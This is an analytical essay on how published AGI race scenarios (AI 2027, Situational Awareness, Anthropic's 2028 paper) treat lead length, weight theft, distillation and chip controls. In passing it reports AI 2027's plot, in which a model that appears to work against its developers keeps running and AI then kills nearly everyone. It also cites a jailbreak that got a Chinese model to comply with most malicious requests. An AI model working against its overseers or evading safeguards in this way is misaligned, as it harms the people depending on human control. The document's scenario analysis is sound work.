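# Assumptions about lead duration and weight theft in published AGI race scenarios

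## What counts as a lead, and what can be stolen

Since 2024, forecasters and AI companies have published scenarios with specific dates for how the United States and China might race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. One of the best known is *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, China steals the best model of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in February 2027, and much of the later story follows from how far behind China then is. By that autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers want to shelve a newer model that seems to be working against them. The main argument against shelving it is that DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company in the story, is "just two months behind". In one of the story's two endings, the model stays in use for that reason,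 and AI goes on to kill nearly everyone.

A good deal therefore hangs on what China took, and on what "two months" measures.

### Weights, secrets and outputs

A modern AI model is a large neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips to run it can use the model without restriction and train it further. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and took thousands of years of processor time, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief would pay only the running cost. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of the network, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

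Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models or run them more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, includes network designs, training recipes, ways of cleaning data and techniques for improving a model after its main training. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the compute (the computing power of AI chips) that a language model needed to reach a given performance. The report gives the example of training models on human ratings of their answers. A spy who obtained this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model trained from then on.

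Third, a rival can take a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, without needing the stronger model's weights. Companies commonly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but American companies object when a competitor does it to theirs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes Chinese labs opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers in bulk. Anthropic, which has a commercial stake because it sells the Claude models, calls these "distillation attacks" and wants legislation to make clear that they are illegal.

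Weights are easier to guard than secrets because they are much larger. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, compares two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of valuable secrets a month, roughly a paragraph of text. (Dean gives the ratio as about a million, but it is about two billion.) A company can keep the weights on a limited set of servers, let staff use the model through interfaces that resist copying, and watch for very large transfers. Secrets can be short enough to remember, and Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at the leading American companies could probably reproduce them from memory. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an overheard phone call could have given away the core idea of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

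Some secrets are too long to pass on in conversation, though. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness that companies could protect even the short ones. He writes that perhaps only dozens of people need the working details of a given breakthrough, and that trading firms keep secrets an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

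Outputs are hard to protect for a different reason: companies make money by selling them. A company can look for fake accounts, but the sure way to prevent distillation is not to release the model. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, the model China steals in the story, so no one can distill it through a customer account.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the gains from stealing weights with those from stealing secrets. Stolen weights provide an immediate capability without further research, but only from a single model that becomes outdated. Stolen secrets let a thief build successive models, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. Their value also depends on how soon others discover the same techniques, which may take weeks or years. Aschenbrenner expected the secrets that American labs would accumulate on the way to AGI to be worth 10 to 100 times more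 compute. Distillation produces an imitation of a model the leader already sells, and Anthropic notes that Chinese labs need a minimum amount of compute to do it effectively. The categories overlap, since a thief who studies stolen weights can recover some of the techniques that produced them.

### RAND's security levels

RAND grades protection on a scale of five security levels, each matched to the strongest attacker it should stop.

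| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
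| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attackers at both SL4 and SL5 are states, and the levels differ largely in how much priority the state gives the operation. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, while SL5 operations are the handful they care about most. RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but says only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. SL5 was still a goal when Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national program to reach it.

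A single security level can mislead, because RAND built its scale for weights. Dean, and then Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, added a parallel scale for secrets, and a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights while staying at level 2 on its secrets. The higher levels of the secrets scale are harder on staff, because protecting secrets means restricting the people who know them, while protecting weights mostly means restricting servers. At level 5, the measures for secrets include on-site housing, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work.

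### The research multiplier and takeoff

The scenarios assume that AI progress will accelerate as AI does more of the research that improves AI. This makes a two-month lead more than the minor commercial advantage it would be if progress were steady.

*AI 2027* tracks this with the AI research and development progress multiplier, or research multiplier for short, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. If AI help lets a lab do in one week what would otherwise have taken a week and a half, its multiplier is 1.5. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to the story, makes the definition stricter by ruling out significant growth in compute. It asks how many weeks of work without post-2024 AI would equal one week with it.

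It is easy to read too much into the multiplier. It includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so it is far lower than the speedup on any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI that made coding about 100 times faster would make research as a whole only about 5 times faster. The multiplier also excludes progress from additional chips. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, so OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 in June 2027 speeds up total progress only about fivefold. A high multiplier also makes a lab run out of ideas sooner. If human researchers would hit diminishing returns and hard limits after five to ten years, a lab with a multiplier of 100 would hit them in 18 to 37 days.

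Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise quickly. People often call a fast takeoff an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it from a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human programmer on AI research tasks but is faster and cheap to copy, to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Over that period their multiplier climbs from 5 to 25, then 250, then 2,000. Their median for its length is about a year, but the 80% range runs from about three months to beyond 2100, and they say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Their group's December 2025 revision, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, in good part because it assumed smaller research speedups beforehand.

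### Measuring a lead

Strictly, a lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. People also measure leads by capability (how much better the leader's AI is today) and by compute (how many more chips the leader has). These measures can move in opposite directions. The following example uses two invented companies, Alder and Birch, and counts progress in "steps", where one step is the progress a lab makes in a month without AI help.

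| | Before AI speeds up research | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, in steps per month | Alder 1, Birch 1 | Alder 10, Birch 5 |
| Capability gap | 6 steps | 20 steps |
| Months since Alder was where Birch is now | 6 | 2 |
| Months Birch needs to reach Alder's present level | 6 | 4 |
| Alder's compute relative to Birch's | 2 times | 2 times |

Birch is catching up in calendar time, but its capability gap has more than tripled and the ratio of chips has not changed. The third and fourth rows matter most for reading the scenarios because people commonly call both "months behind", although the two measures agree only while the companies progress at the same speed.

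*AI 2027* gives all the measures for August 2027. DeepCent is two months behind, its AIs provide a research multiplier of 10 compared with 25 on the American side, and it has 10% of the world's compute compared with OpenBrain's 20%. The two months seem to measure how long ago OpenBrain was at DeepCent's current level, since OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June. DeepCent is moving at about half OpenBrain's pace, so it would probably need more than two months to reach OpenBrain's August level.

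A nonfiction paper from Anthropic also describes the lead in both months and compute. It puts the best American models at least several months ahead of China's, and cites an estimate that America would have roughly 11 times China's compute if Washington tightened its export controls. These figures are compatible because the months measure the gap between existing models, while compute is an input to future ones.

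The size of a lead also depends on whether one compares released or internal models. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for internal use, so an outsider who judged the race in January 2027 by the products on sale would compare DeepCent's best model with the older Agent-1 and underestimate OpenBrain's lead. Anyone giving a figure for a lead should always state which kind of model it refers to.

### Reading the scenarios

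The three main documents make different kinds of claim. In the essay Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that American labs should lock down their weights and secrets with the government's help, and he describes the race to show what happens if they don't. Anthropic's policy paper uses "two hypothetical future scenarios" for 2028 to illustrate what might follow if Washington does or does not tighten chip controls and curb distillation. The company assigns no probability to either scenario.

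*AI 2027* is the only scenario here meant to be judged as a forecast. The AI Futures Project describes its goal as "predictive accuracy" and says that the story is not a recommendation. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. It first wrote the race ending, which it considered more plausible, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful route from roughly the same starting point.

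Even so, nobody on the team expected events to unfold as written. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. They chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as government involvement and whether the AIs share human goals, and then had to fill in specifics. Lifland gave the exact goals that the story's AIs develop perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and any other specific answer would have been unlikely too. Even a story with ten independent turns, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but its median forecasts were somewhat later because so much of the probability lay in the years after.

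Lifland pointed out that choosing the most likely event at every step makes a story too calm to be realistic. If each month has a 3% chance of some wild event, the chance of at least one over two years is slightly better than even, yet a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one. Lifland thought in hindsight that *AI 2027* had probably erred in this way.

The team could adjust its compute figures late in the writing without changing much else. The theft matters more to the plot, because Lifland names it as the reason China is only a few months behind when OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down. The AI Futures Project also treats the theft as one of the firmer parts of the plot. Its war game opens in April 2027, with the weights already stolen, because the project considers this the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

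## The case for securing a long lead, in Situational Awareness and Anthropic's 2028 scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner built much of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, around the idea that leaks would determine the size of the American lead. That was ten months before *AI 2027*. Anthropic made a similar case in its May 2026 paper on 2028, though it worries about different leaks. Both argue that the United States could be a year or more ahead of China when AI passes human level, that a lead this long would make the transition safer, and that the United States will lose it only through leaks that policy could stop.

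### How the lead would leak

Aschenbrenner gives no single figure for the lead. He expects American labs to be years ahead by default if they keep their secrets. He describes a healthy lead as about two years, and he illustrates the harm from bad security by comparing a lead of one to two years with one of one to two months. He also thinks bad security could lose America the race outright, because China might build data centers faster and take fewer precautions.

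The long lead would come from better algorithms. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, he estimates that algorithms become half an order of magnitude more efficient each year, so a lab needs about a third of the previous year's compute to get the same result. Leading labs had stopped publishing their methods by 2024, and his 10- to 100-fold advantage would build up from these unpublished gains. He estimated that American export controls had raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. He also thought labs would soon run out of internet text to train on. Labs might get past this "data wall" by letting models learn from their own attempts, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself, but a rival without the method could not get past it, however many chips it had.

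Aschenbrenner doesn't convert his multiple of compute into months, but it can be done using his other figures. He estimates that chips and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, so a lab's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows about tenfold annually. If a follower had as many chips as the leader and grew at the same pace, but its methods were ten times less efficient, it would need a year to reach the leader's present level. If its methods were a hundred times less efficient, it would need two years. This range is close to the lead of one to two years he wants to protect.

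In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He considered secrets the urgent problem because the labs were already working out the methods for AGI, while GPT-4's weights would have done China little good. He thought weights would become more valuable to steal than secrets once a model could do AI research. He wanted work on protecting them to start at once, because it would take years and require new hardware and redesigned data centers. He argued that a lab that started late would have to either continue and let China steal the result, or wait for better security while its lead shrank.

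Aschenbrenner answers two objections that were common at the time. The first was that strict security would slow American research. He replies that moving at 90% of the pace and keeping the gains as a national advantage is better than keeping none of them. A 10% slowdown over two years would set research back about two and a half months, while a complete leak would eliminate the lead. He concedes that a single company might still refuse, since the slowdown would put it at a disadvantage to its American competitors. The second objection was that stolen methods are useless without the know-how of the people who developed them. He thinks Chinese labs already have the engineering skill for large training runs, and that someone could explain the rest in an hour's call.

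Aschenbrenner most fears that an AI able to do an AI researcher's job will be stolen just as takeoff begins. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that by about 2027 American chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed. These automated researchers might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A thief could start the same process no matter how far behind it had been, and "any lead the US had would vanish."

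The theft would put China level with the United States on the day it happened. Aschenbrenner's own account of takeoff suggests that China would stay level only if it also had comparable compute, or made up for the shortage by taking fewer precautions. A country's chips limit both how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do. Aschenbrenner calls limited compute for experiments the most important bottleneck, and expects a million times more research labor to speed up progress only about tenfold. A thief with a tenth of America's chips could still run 10 million AI researchers, but they would have far fewer experiments to learn from.

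In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could get that compute. Its factories could make 7-nanometer chips, which he estimated were two to three times worse value than Nvidia's. He considered this tolerable because chip manufacturing is a small part of a data center's cost. He expected electricity to be the tighter constraint, but China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

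### What a longer lead would buy

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner describes "cashing in" part of the lead. In the middle of takeoff, a lab might need to stop for six months to check that it can trust its AIs, or move much of its compute from making them more capable to making them safe. A lab with a two-year lead could pause for that long and still be 18 months ahead, but a rival would pass a lab that was only two months ahead. A longer lead would also give governments time to develop defenses against new weapons and officials time to think.

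A long lead would also help the United States negotiate with China. Once it was clear that America would win, it could promise to leave China alone and share the benefits of AI, in exchange for rules on safety and on who may build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty before then is fanciful. Arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain a decisive advantage from a few months of secret work.

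Aschenbrenner believes a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let it destroy more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. In a fast takeoff, he thinks a few months could be enough. A two-month lead might therefore be long enough to defeat China but too short to make the AI safe. If a decade of algorithmic progress fits into a year, two months contain about 20 months' worth of it, which could matter a great deal in a war. AI could speed up safety research as well, but presidents and lab directors would still have only two months to make decisions.

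### Evidence, analogy and assertion

Aschenbrenner's best evidence is for how weak security was in 2024. Google DeepMind had rated itself 0 on its own published security scale of 0 to 4, where only level 4 offered a chance against a determined major power. A Google engineer had copied confidential files by pasting them into a notes program and saving the notes as PDFs. By Aschenbrenner's account, the engineer was caught only because he drew attention to himself by setting up startups in China. Aschenbrenner has weaker evidence that private companies could not protect their weights from China. He relies on an unnamed security expert, who thought that China would probably succeed even against an all-out private effort if the theft were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the risk below 10%.

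Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb to illustrate the value of secrecy. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite looked suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, so the German program turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner calls this a decisive wrong path. But a correct measurement by Bothe would have ended the secret's value. The example also concerns scientists agreeing not to publish, whereas Aschenbrenner is worried about spies. Soviet spies later got a great deal out of the Manhattan Project.

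*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an assessment of the essay's forecasts, raises a further problem with the comparison with the bomb. Governments could control the uranium-235 or plutonium-239 that a bomb needs, but anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can duplicate them without limit. The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the chip supply, and Anthropic would have controls placed on that.

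Other parts of the case are assertions. Aschenbrenner does not derive the 12 to 24 months before the leak, or the claim that American labs would be years ahead without it. He also assumes that whoever holds a long lead would use some of it for safety.

### Objections to the race for a lead

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume Aschenbrenner's premises and argue that they count against racing. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia could reasonably see an American project to build it as a threat to their survival. They might attack the project's data centers and chip factories before it succeeded, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike, hoping the war stayed small. A rival would hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or thought it could still win the race. A long and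 visible American lead would convince rivals that they couldn't win, so the lead Aschenbrenner wants for safety could make war more likely.

They also argue that a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, since rivals could match a slow one, and that the risk of losing control of the AI is theoretically highest during a fast jump. Even if the AI stayed under control, the people running the project would have so much power at home that democratic checks probably could not contain it.

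Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which both would rather hold back together and each races only because it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, inspections could prevent a race, and Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI.

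Aschenbrenner saw the danger of a first strike. He wants to deter attacks on American data centers by threatening nuclear retaliation, and he would offer China a deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. But he would make that offer once China is clearly losing, when its reasons to strike are strongest. He has a better answer on inspections. He expects labs to run their automated researchers on the same chips that serve their customers, so a commercial data center could become part of a superintelligence project with little more than a software change.

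Another difficulty is that a lead over China gives an American lab no lead over its American competitors. If OpenAI were two years ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of Google, it would still feel pressure to hurry. Aschenbrenner's solution is a national project that absorbs the leading labs by 2027 or 2028. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds no sign of such a merger by May 2026. It also notes that OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner had worked, but dissolved the team three weeks before his essay appeared. Aschenbrenner himself considered American research far ahead of China's at that point, yet the lead had done little for safety at OpenAI.

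Writers also disagree about how much lead safety requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would have too small an effect on the race to matter, and might not even slow America down. If so, ordinary precautions don't need a two-year lead, and the case for one depends on measures that would cause as much delay as Aschenbrenner's six-month pause.

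Finally, the case for a long lead depends on when AGI is expected to arrive. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that leaders who believe an existential contest will end within a few years can justify almost anything, and that even a decade's delay would leave time for safety research and for building trust between governments. His point about how much the policy depends on the date still stands, but his technical reasons for expecting a delay now look weak. He wrote that language models could not reason, and models trained to reason step by step appeared within months.

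### How the predictions have fared

Reviewers have generally rated the technical claims in Situational Awareness more favorably than its political ones. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), whose author had substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude, grades eight predictions. Three were on track in June 2026, two were open, two were too early to judge and one was wrong. On effective compute, the scorecard relies on Nathan Delisle's June 2025 audit, which found that growth roughly matched Aschenbrenner's prediction.

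It marks wrong the prediction most relevant to the lead, which was that open models, whose weights anyone can download, would fade while secret methods gave America a durable advantage. It puts the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max only three to six months behind the best American ones. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation that Jamie Harris had Claude carry out in March, reaches a similar view. It credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing fiercer competition and continued weak security, but finds that he missed how much Chinese labs would invent for themselves.

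These findings don't show that Aschenbrenner was wrong about security. He predicted a long lead if the labs protected their secrets and a short one if they didn't. The labs stayed insecure, and the lead stayed short. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that he was wrong about how China would catch up, because Chinese labs relied on published papers and reverse engineering instead of stealing weights. But he had expected stolen secrets, not weights, to be China's most likely way of keeping up. The lack of a known theft also proves little, since someone who memorizes a secret may leave no trace of taking it.

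The evidence of independent invention is more damaging. According to the scorecard, the research group Epoch AI regards two of DeepSeek's network designs as real advances. If Chinese labs can devise such methods themselves, locking down American labs would have gained less time than the years Aschenbrenner hoped for. The scorecard's author told a skeptical reader that lockdown delays rivals but does not deny them the methods.

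Open models pose risks even when they lag. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* argues that these risks are generally harder to mitigate, and criticizes scenarios for leaving open models out. A two-year lead would give America two years to prepare before anyone could download a model as good as its present best, and no government could recall that model once it was released.

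The US government has also departed from Aschenbrenner's forecast that it would tighten its control as AGI approached. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* recounts that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and that in January 2026 the government began considering export licenses for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The assessment also notes that Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund built around his forecasts, and that the policies he recommends could raise the value of some of the fund's bets.

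The scorecard lists two developments, either of which would reopen its verdict on the American advantage. The first is the gap growing beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. The second is evidence that distillation explains much of the performance of open models, together with a lasting way to block it. Anthropic's first scenario is close to a forecast that both will happen.

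### Anthropic's two futures

In Anthropic's first scenario, the US government follows the company's advice. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and China doesn't match that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the government does nothing or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China might then gain the advantage by adopting slightly weaker AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

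The argument starts from compute. With more chips, a lab can train larger models, serve more customers, and run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. As AI does more of the research, more chips also mean more AI researchers. An advantage in chips should therefore grow into an advantage in all of these areas. By this reasoning, China should be far behind, because an analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

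Chinese models are much closer to American ones than those figures suggest, and Anthropic blames two kinds of leak. The first is of American chips. Smugglers bring some into China, and prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asian data centers. As of May 2026, American law allowed this because it restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

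The second leak is access to American models, which Chinese labs distill and use as tools in their own research. Anthropic expects that stopping both leaks, and tightening controls on the equipment and servicing that China's chipmakers need, would widen the gap in models toward the gap in chips.

Anthropic argues, much as Aschenbrenner does, that a longer lead is safer because close rivals make companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It also expects a large lead to give America more influence in safety talks with China. As evidence, it notes that only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason not to want Chinese labs in front, but it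 doesn't show that American labs would be more careful if they were further ahead. In Anthropic's better scenario, several American labs still share the frontier, and the company doesn't explain what would stop them from racing one another.

### Where 12 to 24 months comes from

Anthropic writes that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" but doesn't say how it arrived at that figure. Deriving it would require knowing what share of China's compute comes from smuggled or rented American chips and how many months of progress Chinese labs owe to distillation, and Anthropic estimates neither. It also gives no total to compare with the $2.5 billion worth of servers.

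A rough calculation gives the same range. Anthropic cites an estimate that, under tighter controls, China would have an eleventh of America's compute. Assuming Chinese labs had equally good methods, they would be about 12 months behind if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, as on Aschenbrenner's trend, and about 25 months behind if only the growth in chips counted, at half an order of magnitude a year.

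This makes the figure plausible but supports it only weakly. The estimate compares whole countries, and a government or company that concentrated its chips on one project could narrow the difference on that project. Anthropic also did not publish this reasoning. The calculation assumes that no one steals the weights, a possibility that Anthropic's scenarios leave out. One successful theft in 2028 could give China the leading American model regardless of export rules.

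Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Chinese labs offer cheaper competitors to Claude. Chip controls would hold those labs back, a ban on distillation would stop them from copying Claude's abilities, and support for American AI exports would help Anthropic find customers abroad. In the better of Anthropic's 2028 scenarios, Chinese companies compete for hardly any market outside a narrow group of autocracies. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) points out that the paper appeared during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports. Anthropic's interests don't make its argument false, and readers can check much of the paper's evidence, which comes from prosecutors, journalists and a government testing center. But the estimated length of the lead rests on the company's own judgment.

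### Objections to the 2028 scenarios

The fullest criticism comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). He complains that people have predicted AGI is two years away for as long as he has worked in the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Ding asks why the date is now 2028. But Anthropic says it expects such systems to *have arrived* by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. Ding's wider argument is that new general-purpose technologies have taken decades to change economies and armies. If AI is similar, a lead of a year or two in the best models decides little. One reader replied that Ding hardly considers whether AI could rapidly improve itself. He addresses this only through an experiment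 in which three OpenAI engineers had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up after it.

He also doubts that China would pull ahead just by having models nearly as good as America's. He says Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and China's army uses civilian technology less efficiently. If he is right, Anthropic's worse future is less dangerous than the company suggests, because China's advantage in that scenario depends on faster adoption.

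Ding is not convinced that a large American lead improves safety. He quotes a theoretical study of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that when each team's progress is private, adding more teams increases the danger at low levels of capability and reduces it at high levels. That finding concerns the number of teams, while Anthropic's claim concerns the gap between them, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic. His more practical objection is that tighter chip controls would make China less willing to cooperate on safety, especially if governments later wanted to use the chips themselves to verify an agreement. Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts but does not account for this effect.

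Ding has also warned that controls could speed up China's own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programs years before the controls, and that its chipmakers remain far behind. That answer is fairly strong over two years, but weaker if powerful AI takes ten years to have its effect, because China would then have time to build the industry it lacks.

### Chips or secrets

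Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want a long lead because it would bring time and bargaining power. They disagree about what keeps China close. Aschenbrenner thought China could find the chips and electricity, so he saw secrets and weights as the things to guard. Anthropic thinks China has the talent and energy but cannot make enough chips. The production figures for 2026 support Anthropic's view, although Aschenbrenner had claimed only that China had a reasonable chance of making advanced chips on a large scale within a few years.

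They also differ on whether the contest has an end. Aschenbrenner expects one side to win and be able to dictate terms. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line, and describes a continuing struggle over whose rules and products prevail.

The leads from chip controls and secrecy would add together. On Aschenbrenner's trend, a rival with equally good methods but an eleventh of the chips would be about a year behind. If its methods were also a tenth as efficient, it would be about two years behind. Chip controls could provide the first year and secrecy the second. A rival that stole the leader's weights would bypass both, since it would already have the leader's current model.

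## The case that theft narrows the lead and chips preserve it, in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, China steals the current model of the leading company, OpenBrain, but still fails to catch up. The theft and a spy's reports cut OpenBrain's lead from about six months to two. After that, China's DeepCent stays behind because it has fewer chips, and in one of the two endings America uses its chips to win back a lead it has given up.

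| Date in the story | DeepCent compared with OpenBrain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | Fewer chips and weaker models |
| February 2027 | Has a copy of OpenBrain's best model | Theft of Agent-2 |
| August to October 2027 | Two months behind | OpenBrain has built better models since the theft |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and builds Agent-5 |
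| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level | OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker, safer model |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Slightly behind | OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute |

### From six months to two

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, equal to 3 million Nvidia H100 chips and twice what it had a year earlier. Just over half of the increase comes from Huawei's chips, and the rest from smuggled and legally imported ones. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The AI Futures Project compares this gap with the one in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. The project thinks the real gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI probably had something as good as R1 for some time before it released o1.

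China's leaders respond by merging the country's AI research around DeepCent and telling their intelligence agencies to try to steal OpenBrain's weights. The agencies already steal algorithmic secrets regularly, but they expect to get the weights perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so they have to choose when to act. Stealing Agent-1 would immediately raise DeepCent's research speed by nearly half. A later model would be worth more, but by then OpenBrain might be too well protected.

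AI 2027 doesn't work out whether China would do better to steal Agent-1 or wait for Agent-2, but its figures favor waiting. If China stole Agent-1 in July 2026, a 50% speedup would give it about three and a half extra months of ordinary algorithmic progress by February 2027. Agent-2 triples the pace of research, so each month with it brings one and a half months more progress than a month with Agent-1. China would make up for the wait two to three months after stealing Agent-2. This assumes that DeepCent gets as much help from a model as OpenBrain does, and that the later theft succeeds.

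In the story, China's gamble on waiting succeeds. OpenBrain restricts full knowledge of Agent-2 to about 200 of its researchers and 50 officials, but some of these people are spies. In February 2027 the President considers nationalizing the company but decides only to add security requirements to its government contract. China steals the weights with an insider's help before the requirements take effect. OpenBrain then has only SL3 protection, which is not meant to stop states. Dean expects it to reach SL4 for weights only in response to the theft. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2, but it has started too late. It has been stealing American secrets too, but they help it little because it has no large AI project of its own.

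An AI that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the theft, and the company tells the White House. The government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the company cuts most of its data centers' outside connections. The President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. By then, China has moved 40% of its AI compute to a single site beside a nuclear power plant and isolated it from outside networks. Dean expects this concentration to help China reach the highest level of protection for weights a few months before the United States does.

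DeepCent's stolen copy of Agent-2 is OpenBrain's latest model for only about a month. DeepCent spends much of that time getting it to run efficiently on a mixture of chips that are hard to connect, and uses Agent-2 for some of the engineering. Meanwhile, thousands of copies of Agent-2 do research for OpenBrain, and in March they help it build Agent-3, which programs better than any human.

By August, DeepCent is two months behind. Besides the stolen weights, it had help from one spy who stayed in place at OpenBrain until that month and sent China the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The AI Futures Project doesn't say how much of the four-month gain came from the weights and how much from the secrets. If the secrets accounted for much of it, perfect protection for Agent-2's weights would have preserved less of the lead than the plot suggests.

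### Why the stolen model does not close the gap

DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has less compute. As in Aschenbrenner's account of takeoff, the main bottleneck is compute for experiments, which a thief doesn't get with the weights. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% to run their experiments.

In AI 2027, China has 10% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. America has seven times as much as China, but OpenBrain has only about twice as much as DeepCent. This is because American companies compete with one another and don't pool their chips, while China gives most of its chips to one project.

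*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, explains where such shares come from. Dean estimates that at the end of 2024 OpenAI used about 5% of the world's AI compute and China used about 14%, including chips in Malaysia and Singapore. China put only a fifth of its share into developing AGI, or about 3% of the world total. Dean expected the leading American company's share to reach 20% by the end of 2027. China's share would be around 12%, with nearly all of it going to a single national effort.

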